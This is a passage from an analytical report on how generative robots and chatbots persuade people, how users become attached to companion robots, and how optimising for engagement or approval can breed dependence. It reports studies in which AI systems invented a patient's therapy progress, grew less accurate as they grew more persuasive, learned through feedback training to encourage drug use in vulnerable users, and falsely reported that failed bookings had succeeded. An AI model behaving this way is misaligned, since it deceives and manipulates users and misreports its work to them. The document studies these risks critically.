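Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, describe this process as a chain in which an agent's knowledge shapes its behaviour, which in turn shapes the user's response. They call this the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model and apply it to chatbots and on-screen characters as well as robots. "Knowledge" here means any information the system uses to produce its replies, whether from training or from instructions.

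Self-knowledge covers the agent's role, personality and abilities. User-knowledge covers the user's age, tastes, mood and earlier conversations. Context-knowledge covers everything else, including medical facts, persuasion techniques and the time of day. Together they affect what the agent says and how it says it, including its voice, gaze and gesture. The user forms attitudes to the agent and to its message, and these determine whether her feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. The robot's body, the difficulty of the task and the presence of other people can alter any part of this process.

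An online experiment with 113 people tested a shortened version of the model. A disembodied chat agent based on GPT-4 advised people on how to divide up resources in decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment. People followed its advice more closely when its instructions included information about them or the decision, mainly because this improved their opinion of the agent and then of its message. Instructions about personality had no significant effect, though the study may have been too small to detect one. The researchers had no reliable way to measure the agent's behaviour, so they left it out and related the instructions directly to people's responses. For now, the model is more useful as a list of factors to vary than as an established explanation. It also doesn't separately include the purpose of the persuasion or who sets it, which are the most important factors when the provider's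 interests differ from the user's.

### A reluctant patient

*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined conversations to show how the chain might work in a care home. ChatGPT-3.5 played a social robot that comes to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The patient's side was fixed: the patient is not in the mood, then still not up for it, then has knee pain, and finally seems to have the flu. The researchers generated 14 scripts from different instructions, without using a robot or a real patient.

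In the script with the fullest instructions, the robot had self-knowledge (it should be expressive and assertive), user-knowledge (the patient was 85 and had worked as an administrative assistant) and context-knowledge (the time of day and a paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy). The robot opened by mentioning walks in the park and playing with grandchildren, and later referred to the patient's active past. When the patient complained of knee pain, it replied that physiotherapy could strengthen the muscles around the knee and reduce inflammation.

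The researchers asked 27 Swiss adults to rate five of the other scripts. The raters found the robot more convincing when its instructions gave it an expressive and assertive personality, and when they included the patient's age and former job. The paragraph on benefits made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's training had already covered them. Only information about the user helped both here and in the chat experiment. However, the raters were 36 years old on average and were judging whether the robot would have convinced them in the patient's place, so their ratings may not reflect how an 85-year-old who does not want to get up would respond.

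Much of what the robot said was ordinary encouragement. It asked what was wrong and offered to adapt the session, and in all 14 scripts it stopped urging once the patient mentioned the flu. Physiotherapists and caregivers had told the research team that a robot should try three times before giving up, but should not persist if going to the session could cause physical harm. By that standard, the robot gave up too soon in four scripts. But after the patient mentioned knee pain, the robot still suggested in most scripts that an adjusted session might help, and in three it strongly recommended one. It had no information that such a session existed or would suit the patient's knee. In three scripts it also referred to progress the patient had made in therapy, although its instructions mentioned none.

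The researchers' conclusion that the robot did not manipulate the patient seems generous. A patient who goes to therapy to protect progress that the robot invented is relying on a reason that may not exist. Since nobody planned the invention, one could call it a mistake rather than manipulation, but not if the provider noticed that such inventions raised attendance and left them in. The instructions also allowed the robot to look sad, which is courteous when a patient reports having the flu but would be manipulative if the provider timed it to wear down refusals. Because one invented fact is more manipulative than three honest reminders, counting the robot's attempts at persuasion does not detect any of these problems.

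Giving the robot more information does not reliably solve the problem either. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that knowing the patient's age made the robot more careful, yet it knew the age in two of the three scripts where it pressed hardest after the knee complaint. They originally generated each script only once. In a later check, they generated the five rated scripts 100 times each with the original model and with two others, and found broadly similar wording. But this check compared vocabulary, and two scripts can share most of their words even if only one urges a patient in pain to exercise.

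### Pepper makes its own case

The same group tested a generative robot with real people in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025). Twelve participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, a Pepper robot running on GPT-4 Turbo argued for whichever option had received the least, answered questions, and let the participant decide again. Participants complied in 22 of 36 attempts (61%), and the resources given to the option the robot argued for rose by 32% on average.

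The changes were modest, and the decisions had no real consequences. Pepper usually asked for another ten francs or one or two more lessons, and a 32% increase would raise a charity's allocation from 25 francs to 33. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its choices without the robot or after reading the same arguments on paper, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Participants' general attitudes to the topics did not appear to change.

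The researchers also varied Pepper's appearance and self-knowledge. Four people met it undressed, four met it in a formal jacket and glasses, and four met it in the same clothes with instructions that described it as a formally dressed professional advisor. These groups complied 6, 7 and 9 times out of 12. Even if every decision were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 6 and 9 about 40% of the time. The decisions were not independent, because each person made three, and one participant accounted for three of the nine in the highest total. The undressed group complied least often but had the largest average increase in amount (46%), probably because of two unusual participants. The study therefore does not support the claim that clothing or self-knowledge makes a robot more persuasive, and Vonschallen and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from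 it.

The transcripts are more informative, especially about how loosely a generative robot follows instructions. The researchers had told Pepper to persist without compromise. It did so with one participant even after two clear refusals, but it stopped trying to persuade two others, although they had asked for its opinion. It complimented people whether or not they complied. It misheard something in 39% of what people said, but usually its reply fitted anyway and nobody noticed. People could not interrupt it. One participant who complied all three times said afterwards that the robot was not persuasive at all, so people can understate a robot's influence as well as overstate it.

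### Following an agent that gives in

A provider could also use more than one artificial speaker to persuade a user. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating in a text chat, with no robot. One agent argued for better habits. In most conditions, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either was persuaded in the third of five turns or stayed sceptical throughout. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

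Participants' acceptance rose sharply when Yuu was persuaded. Among those who had chatted with Yuu first, attitudes shifted 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu was not. But compared with having no second agent, a persuaded Yuu did not significantly increase the shift, while an unpersuaded Yuu significantly reduced it. The clearest effect is therefore that a sceptical companion makes people harder to persuade. The design may also have exaggerated Yuu's influence, because participants first practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which drew their attention to Yuu's reaction.

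If the effect holds outside the laboratory, it could protect users as well as make them more vulnerable. A second agent that raises real objections might help someone resist a sales pitch. But if a provider has programmed the agent to act persuaded, it gives the user false evidence that the argument is good, which is manipulation even if every fact in the argument is true.

### Large trials with text

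The best measurements of persuasion by language models come from trials in which people typed to a program, and none of these trials tested a robot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the ability to reply seems to matter.

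Personalisation, which meant giving the models information about a person's views and background, added only 0.43 points on average, much less than many people had feared. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the time. A robot's provider could train a similar model on recordings from its customers' homes and use it to choose every sentence the robot says for its persuasive effect.

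More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The invented benefits in the physiotherapy scripts may be a small example of the same problem.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had trained against them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally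 persuasive. Ten months later, in most cases, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A care robot usually needs to get people to act, and information may matter less for that than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions that changed opinions most did not change behaviour most. People's sense of having learned something was associated with changes in opinion but not with action. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked to a model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, while those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. An effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

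Knowing about the persuasion may not protect people much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed such products first. When the chatbot promoted them, 55.5% did, even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored product.

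Concealment weakened persuasion far more in an eight-week field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants had already used the chatbot for four weeks, but this familiarity did not make up for the lack of opportunities to raise the policy, which the chatbot never mentioned to 40% of those assigned to the covert version.

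### What a body might change

The chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject, but a care robot can roll into the room and bring up physiotherapy because that is its job. The tiny effect that Velez and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to how much a robot can persuade people when it urges them openly every day. It is a better guide to a robot with a hidden agenda, since one that kept turning breakfast conversation to basic income would be as conspicuous as a chatbot that did the same.

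Speech, on the other hand, limits how much a robot can say. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, one of the long replies in the 2026 trials would take two minutes to say, and few people would listen to several of those. A robot that spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation could say about 1,000 words, while the unrestricted models wrote roughly 1,900 and the restricted ones about 350. If persuasion depends on the number of words, a talking robot should be less persuasive than the unrestricted models and more persuasive than the restricted ones, before allowing for pauses and mishearing. Speech also leaves no text to reread or check, which could make a false claim easier to forget or harder to challenge.

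It is not known whether a robot's face and gestures would make up for its using fewer words. Gaze and gesture have helped scripted robots, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Personalisation could matter more at home than it did in the political trials. The same facts about a tax policy suit most listeners, but whether someone should go to physiotherapy this morning depends on her knee, how she slept and what she hopes to be able to do again, and a robot that lives with her could know all of this. All 12 people who met Pepper thought it would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. Testing these effects would require the same model to speak through a robot, a loudspeaker and a screen to people who have used it for months, about decisions they care about. According to Vonschallen and colleagues,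 earlier studies found generative robots more engaging than voice and text agents but did not measure whether people changed their decisions.

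## How people become attached to robots

People who live with a robot for months often grow fond of it, and some say they are attached to it. Psychologists reserve the word "attachment" for a stronger bond than fondness. The difference matters for control because a strong bond makes a robot harder to give up.

### Four signs of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the mid-20th century to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth then tested it by observing how infants reacted to their caregivers' behaviour. *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rabb, Law and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four criteria for attachment that grew out of this work. The person stays close to the attachment figure and becomes distressed when they are apart. The figure also acts as a safe haven, which the person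 turns to for comfort in distress, and as a secure base, whose availability gives the person the confidence to explore. Adults show the same pattern with romantic partners, and some owners do with their pets.

Suppose the widow with the generative robot has moved its charging dock from the hall to her bedroom. She talks to it when she wakes at night with her heart racing. When it is away for a week for repair, she sleeps badly and keeps asking her son when it will be back. She seems to seek closeness to the robot, use it as a safe haven and feel distress at separation, but each behaviour has a more ordinary possible explanation. She may want the robot near the tablets she keeps in her bedroom, and she may talk to it at night because nobody else is awake. She may miss it much as she would miss a broken telephone.

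Nothing in her behaviour yet suggests that the robot is a secure base for her. It would have to lead her to resume things she had given up, such as walking to the shops alone, because she knows it will be there when she gets back. If she stops going out so that she can be near it, she is more like the infants Ainsworth classed as anxious, who tried to stay as close to their caregivers as possible.

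Attachment is a bond with a particular figure. If a company replaced a widow's robot with another of the same model and with the same memories, and she settled down with it at once, her bond was with the personality rather than the machine. If any talking device would have satisfied her equally well, she was probably not attached at all.

She could fail this whole test and still enjoy the robot or find it good company. She could also attribute human traits to it, such as getting bored while she is out, without ever turning to it when she is frightened. People also form one-sided, or "parasocial", bonds with media figures. *Loneliness to consumption intention* traces the study of these bonds to Horton and Wohl, who described how audiences relate to performers as if they knew them. Unlike a newsreader, a robot answers its owner by name, so her bond with it can feel mutual when it is not.

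Researchers often blur these distinctions. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, define attachment to AI as a one-way emotional bond that people form by interacting with it directly, which would cover much ordinary fondness. Rabb and colleagues say that many robot researchers took their definition from the design writer Donald Norman, who treated attachment to an object as the sum of one's good experiences with it. They say these researchers then interpreted their results as if they had found the stronger bond that psychologists study. Rabb and colleagues instead propose a spectrum, on which a strong attachment meets all four criteria to a high degree and a weak one meets only some of them, or all of them slightly.

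They also set aside bonds in which the person looks after the robot. Many designers encourage such bonds by making a robot seem helpless, because people who feel responsible for a robot accept it more readily. Both kinds of bond matter for control, because a provider could exploit a customer's fear of being alone or her guilt about a robot that seems to need her.

### What the studies measured

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues recently applied the strict definition to research on robots and chatbots. Their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 original studies and concluded that none establishes full attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) describes the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*. The review treats people's involvement with these systems as a wide spectrum, not a path from warm feelings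 to a disorder. Use counts as problematic only if people lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another 2026 review, notes that there is no official clinical diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

The conclusion rests on only 12 studies and a search that cannot be fully repeated. The team lost the detailed records of its original database search, so nobody can check what the first screening left out. It later verified every study against published records, dropped a dissertation and a healthcare survey, and added a study it had missed. It does not present the 12 as a complete set, and two of them had not been peer reviewed. Missing search records seem to be a common problem in this field. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*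 (Yan, 2026), which covers 51 papers on conversational AI, also lacks complete search histories.

A larger difficulty is that a study's findings depend on what it measures. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon (2025) reviewed 30 studies of bonds between people and robots, selected from 3,772 database records. The studies used questionnaires about friendship, love, pets, consumer products and the rapport between customers and shop staff. Eight relied on original or unvalidated questions. Several asked whether the robot was friendly, warm or cuddly, which Mitchell and Jeon point out does not measure attachment directly. Sixteen of the 30 studies lasted a day or less, which is too short for people to become attached enough to miss the robot much.

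The two reviews therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and Jeon report that attachment-related scores rose in 16 of 17 studies, either over time or after the researchers changed something about the robot. They conclude that attachment grows with time spent together, with a distinct identity such as a name or a life story, and with the ability to communicate. Impram and Szabo conclude that no one has shown the whole pattern of attachment. People can grow steadily fonder of a robot without showing that whole pattern, but few of these studies could have detected it if they had. The effects of the individual factors are also less certain than the result of 16 in 17 suggests. In one of the 30 studies, 60 adults drove in a simulator with a small humanoid robot that assisted them, and naming the robot made no significant difference to how attached they felt.

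A few experiments came closer to the theory. In a 2022 study by Manor and colleagues, 36 adults interacted with a robot that looked like an object. When its gestures were responsive, they found it attentive, supportive and trustworthy, and felt more secure. This is roughly what a safe haven requires, although the interaction lasted only one laboratory session and nobody was in real distress. In a study of 60 adults by Kim and colleagues, people reported more attachment to a Nao robot when it acted as their caregiver than when they took care of it. That supports the decision by Rabb and colleagues to focus on what robots do for people, although the questionnaire used to measure attachment was written for consumer products.

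### Robot pets in dementia care

The robot seal Paro has had more formal testing than most companion robots. In these tests, it has usually helped people somewhat, for reasons that may have little to do with its being a robot. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a 2023 review, describes an 18-month study of 30 people with dementia in a home for older people. In individual 15-minute sessions every few months, some met Paro and others met a stuffed lion. People talked more to Paro, showed more positive expressions with it, and reportedly felt less lonely. Both groups interacted more with staff.

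Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a much larger trial in 2017. In 28 Australian care homes, 415 people with dementia received a working Paro, a Paro with its robotic functions disabled, or usual care. Sessions lasted 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. People looked at and talked to the working robot more than the disabled one. The working robot did better than usual care on measures of pleasure and agitation, but the researchers could not show that it did better than the disabled version. Much of the benefit may come from holding something soft and having regular visits.

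Evidence that robot pets reduce loneliness is limited. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a 2019 review of robot pets in care homes, found two studies that compared loneliness with and without a robot, one using Paro and one using the robot dog Aibo. Each reported a significant decrease. When the reviewers pooled the results, the average decrease was about half a standard deviation, which would be a worthwhile improvement, but the range of plausible values ran from a large improvement to a slight worsening.

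The Aibo study, by Marian Banks and colleagues, is unusual because it measured attachment and loneliness separately. Some residents were visited by Aibo, some by a living dog and some by neither. Aibo reduced loneliness about as much as the real dog did, and the residents scored high on a questionnaire about attachment to pets. But residents with higher attachment scores were not the ones whose loneliness fell most. If that holds more generally, designers could relieve loneliness without trying to make people attached, and a strong bond would be poor evidence that a robot was helping its user.

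The evidence on cheaper robot cats and dogs is similar. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a 2021 review, mentions reports that some people with dementia formed a strong bond with their pets. However, the only study in it that measured loneliness involved older adults without dementia. Their loneliness fell within a month and was still lower after two. Questionnaires are hard to use with people who have advanced dementia, who may be unable to explain whether they are distressed because the robot has gone or for some other reason. Staff and relatives therefore have to judge by observation whether there is a bond, and those who chose the robot may be inclined to see one.

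### Robots that stay for months

Some of the best evidence on separation comes from a study by Yamazaki and colleagues, which Mitchell and Jeon summarise. In the four-month study, thirteen people with an average age of 83 lived with RoBoHoN, a small talking humanoid. When the researchers ended the study and took the robots away, participants described loneliness that lasted from a few days to more than two months. On an adapted version of a standard questionnaire about close relationships, participants were also less avoidant with the robot than with other people, meaning that they were more comfortable with closeness. Since a robot does not gossip or lose patience, this need not mean that the bond was strong. But the loneliness is a sign of attachment that a one-day study could not have found.

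*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or psychosis that began late in life. They tried the robot, RoBoHoN, for two to five months, went without it for two, and then had it at home for 18 months. They said they enjoyed talking to it, and four of the five wanted to keep it. Standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. The women may have benefited in ways the scales missed, but people can also want to keep a robot that does not measurably help them. Wanting to keep it does not by itself show attachment either, since people also want to keep appliances they are not attached to, such as televisions.

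Questionnaires depend on what people choose to say, so Takada and colleagues compared owners' answers with the robots' logs. They spent two months studying 259 owners of LOVOT, a wheeled home robot with animated eyes. Owners who scored higher on a scale of bonding with pets tended to interact more with the robot, and hugging seemed the most promising objective sign of a bond. Hugging is a way of seeking closeness, but the logs don't record whether an owner hugged the robot because she was upset or because it had approached her. A provider could still use such logs to rank its customers by how attached they seem to be, without asking them anything.

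The best evidence that robots benefit people at home comes from a two-month study described in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, published in 2026. Of 60 older adults who lived alone, 30 received an AI care robot and 30 did not. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the group with robots. The review also covers a study of Hyodol, another companion robot for older people, in which some groups of users became slightly less lonely and depressed, but the change was not statistically significant. A third study in the review, a pilot in which 15 older people repeatedly met the robot LOVOT, found improvements but had no comparison group. These results don't show whether anyone was attached to the robots.

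Generative robots have hardly any record of this kind yet. The same review describes interviews with 25 people in London and Osaka about a companion robot that uses a language model. Participants liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy, and robots replacing human contact. If communication does strengthen bonds, people could become attached more easily to robots with better language models than to the scripted robots in most of the research.

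A robot can also inspire affection while doing almost nothing. Mollen and colleagues gave 14 young adults BlockBot, a 12-centimetre cube with a smiley face on its screen, for about six weeks. It could not speak or move, and only showed whether it was awake or asleep, depending on its battery. People gave it a name and a gender and sent the researchers pictures and messages about it. The researchers attribute the bond to the time and space that owner and robot shared. They had also asked for the messages, which encouraged people to treat the cube as a character and may have made them fonder of it. Still, the study suggests that people could grow fond of a robot even if its provider removed most of its social cues.

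### Bomb disposal robots

Military field robots are a harder test of whether people become attached to robots, because nobody designs them to be liked. They are remote-controlled machines with tracks and a gripper, not social robots in the sense used here. For research published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal specialists, whose work involved sending these robots towards bombs. Many had named their robots, and some felt anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. They also described the robots as tools and said that these feelings did not affect their work.

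The soldiers relied on the robot to work, but nothing suggests that they turned to it for comfort when they were afraid. It could be called a literal secure base because it let them approach danger from a distance, but a helmet also protects soldiers from danger. Their sadness may have been partly grief for a kind of teammate and partly frustration at losing equipment that kept them alive. Interviews with 23 volunteers looking back on their service cannot separate the two, and soldiers might be reluctant to admit that a robot had ever made them hesitate.

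A better-known story suggests that feelings can interfere with a decision. In 2007 the *Washington Post* reported that an army colonel had halted a test of a mine-clearing robot, calling it inhumane. The many-legged robot cleared mines by stepping on them, losing its legs one by one. The colonel's reaction was sympathy for a machine that seemed to be suffering, and it required no history with the robot. For human control, this is at least as troubling as attachment, because it shows that a person with full authority over a robot may not want to use it.

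### Children

Nine of the 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review involved only children, and these studies mostly measured friendship or rapport. Weiss and colleagues watched 129 children and 18 adults meet Aibo in a shopping mall. The children credited the robot dog with thoughts and feelings and treated it as a playmate, while the adults discussed what it might be useful for. In another study, which lasted two months, children aged five to 12 were more likely to see a Nao robot as a friend if it used their names and mentioned how they had done before. A generative robot with a record of past conversations can do both with every child it meets.

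Kory-Westlund and Breazeal linked the bond to compliance in a study of 86 children aged three to eight who met Tega, a fluffy robot with an animated face. For some of the children, the robot matched its speaking speed and pitch to the child's and explained that it had trouble hearing. Those children felt closer to it and complied more with its requests. The experiment lasted less than a day, so it shows that a child can quickly warm to a robot, but not whether the child would turn to it in distress or miss it later. It also does not show whether the children complied because they felt close to the robot or because the same design features produced both the closeness and the compliance.

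### People who build conversational machines

ELIZA is usually cited to show that knowing how a machine works does not make people less susceptible to attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at MIT in the 1960s as a text program with no body, and it mostly turned what people typed into questions, as a therapist might. TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions* recounts Weizenbaum's surprise that people confided in it although they knew it was a program. In a 1976 book, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request suggests that she was telling it something personal, but not that she was attached to it. Weizenbaum, who understood the program best, was alarmed and spent much of his later career warning against such reactions.

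In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. His job was to test whether it produced discriminatory language, and he reached this view by exchanging typed messages with it. He published some of their conversations and arranged for a lawyer to speak to it. Google rejected his conclusion, suspended him and later dismissed him. Lemoine was trying to protect a system he believed had a mind, which puts him in the caregiver's role. Nothing he made public shows that he depended on LaMDA to feel safe.

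The evidence about builders is anecdotal. These stories are famous because they are strange, and many other people worked on LaMDA without coming to the same view. The closest thing to a systematic study in Mitchell and Jeon's review followed sixteen students who built and programmed Lego robots over two months. The students grew fonder of the robots and disliked having to take them apart, but their scores on a questionnaire adapted from research on pets did not match the affection they described. Pride in a term's work could explain much of this attachment. It would be useful to know whether professional developers feel the same reluctance, since they may have to alter or withdraw a robot.

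### When the provider ends the service

Company failures have shown how some owners react to losing a robot, which researchers could hardly test by taking robots away from thousands of households. Jibo, a tabletop robot with a round, face-like screen, reached American homes in 2017. Its maker collapsed the following year, and in 2019 the robots announced that their servers would soon shut down, thanked their owners for having them around, and danced. Some owners publicly described the loss as the death of a companion.

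Moxie was a small robot that talked with children aged about five to ten about feelings and friendship, and later used a language model to do so. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that a funding round had failed and that the company was closing. The robot cost about $800 and needed the company's servers to hold conversations. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and the company offered parents help explaining it.

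These cases are the most natural evidence available on separation from robots, but they are poor measurements. Nobody knows how many owners were indifferent, because indifferent owners had little reason to post videos. A child may also cry when a favourite toy breaks, and a parent may be upset about losing $800. Distress at separation is one of four signs of attachment, and the shutdowns provide little evidence of the other three. They do show that some people grieved over robots outside a laboratory, without a researcher asking how close they felt.

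A chatbot provider can remove part of a companion and leave the rest. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes how users on an online forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, although the app still worked and still answered to the same name. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a newer study in which some users grieved when an AI companion received a personality update. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review of such reactions, states that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder. The Replika case and the newer study concern software, but a generative robot could be changed in the same way.

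The provider can change or end the service whether or not a user's bond with her robot meets a strict psychological definition of attachment. A user who would be badly distressed to lose her robot has reason to give in if the provider raises the subscription price, weakens her privacy settings or has the robot say how sad it would be to go. Jibo's farewell was probably meant kindly, but a provider could have used the same voice and dance to ask for money.

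People can also lose a robot they are attached to because its maker goes bankrupt, a risk that is smaller with ordinary objects. Rabb and colleagues cite experiments in which people scored higher on attachment to objects after researchers had led them to think about how unreliable those close to them could be. The researchers suggested that this was because an object is always there. A stuffed seal does not depend on its maker staying in business. A robot that runs on a distant server may seem just as dependable to its owner, but it works only as long as somebody pays for the server. After the announcement about Moxie, Embodied released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers. Families could then keep the robot going without the company, but only if they could install the software or find someone to do it for them.

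## How rewarding engagement can produce dependence

Most providers of companion robots and chatbots need to keep customers to pay for their servers. A provider can count how many minutes people talk to the system, how often they come back, or how many replies they approve of, and then tune the system to raise that count. This can make customers dependent even if nobody at the company wants it to. If a certain way of talking makes people want the system more, they use it more, the count rises, and the next round of tuning favours that way of talking again.

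Companies do measure engagement and tune for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app company Chai Research did this. The company used signals from users' conversations to train a second model that scored possible replies, and the chatbot discarded low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same method to pick persuasive replies. Chai's figures do not show that the chatbot changed what users wanted, which the loop requires. The product may have become more popular simply because people found the new replies less dull.

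### When wants depend on what the system does

Most methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the user is in some state *θ* at each step, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action *a*, and the user's next state depends on both *θ* and *a*. The reward *R*(*θ*, *a*) is how good the action is in the eyes of the user at that moment. Recommender systems usually substitute a measure of engagement, such as clicks. Leaving aside changes in the outside world, a system that maximises total reward over *n* steps picks the actions with the highest expected value of

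*R*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*θ*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

The first action adds an immediate reward to this sum and helps determine *θ*₂, and therefore every later reward. An action that the user dislikes now can still maximize the sum if it makes them respond more strongly later. In one of the paper's examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns −100. But it also makes him a believer, and each further one earns +100. Over three or more steps, the system earns the highest total by always showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the user can change only once. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward, the best policy over a long enough period is to change the user.

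The same reasoning applies to minutes of use. Suppose a provider can choose between two policies for the widow's robot (the numbers here are invented). Under policy A, the robot chats pleasantly when she speaks to it, and she uses it for 20 minutes a day. Under policy B, it tells her how much it missed her and asks her to stay a little longer. She finds this tiresome and uses it for only 15 minutes on the first day, but her use grows by one minute each day. After *n* days, her total is 20*n* minutes under A and 15*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 minutes under B.

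| Days counted | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 140 minutes | 126 minutes |
| 11 | 220 minutes | 220 minutes |
| 14 | 280 minutes | 301 minutes |
| 30 | 600 minutes | 885 minutes |

By day 30 she is spending 44 minutes a day with the robot under policy B. A company would choose A if it compared the policies for a week and B if it compared them for two weeks, and it could make either choice without knowing what the robot was saying to her.

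The example assumes that policy B causes the growth in her use, that the growth never slows, that she never gives the robot up, and that the provider values a minute on day 30 as much as a minute on day one. If her use under B levelled off at 20 minutes a day, for instance, B would remain 15 minutes behind in total. Even if use keeps growing, the loop produces emotional dependence only if people would also find it hard to cut down. Someone learning Italian from a robot for a holiday might work up from 15 minutes a day to 44 and stop without difficulty afterwards.

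Judging policies over a shorter period would rule out B here, but it would not work in every case. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but reduces trust later, so tuning for a single day's clicks favours it and tuning for a longer period does not. Tuning a system to the user's original wishes has a different drawback. If the widow wanted constant company in the month after her husband died, a robot tuned to her wishes at that time would keep providing it after she had begun to prefer her friends, and might even draw her back to the robot.

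### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a language model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated all the users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, then repeatedly collected conversations and ratings and trained the model on them.

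Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users who were tempted by drugs or violence rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

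Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of booking at all. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

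Most of these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model had little opportunity to make the simulated users more dependent and mainly exploited weaknesses they already had. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, although the researchers think this was because their training method became unstable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tuning can lead a model to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but weak evidence that tuning makes users vulnerable. The 2% result is still worrying for a robot provider, because a company that checked how its robots treated the average customer could miss what they said to the loneliest.

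Real users also approve of some replies that may harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those whose chatbot tended to take their side trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The "dependence" in the title refers to this stated intention to use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than finding it hard to stop.

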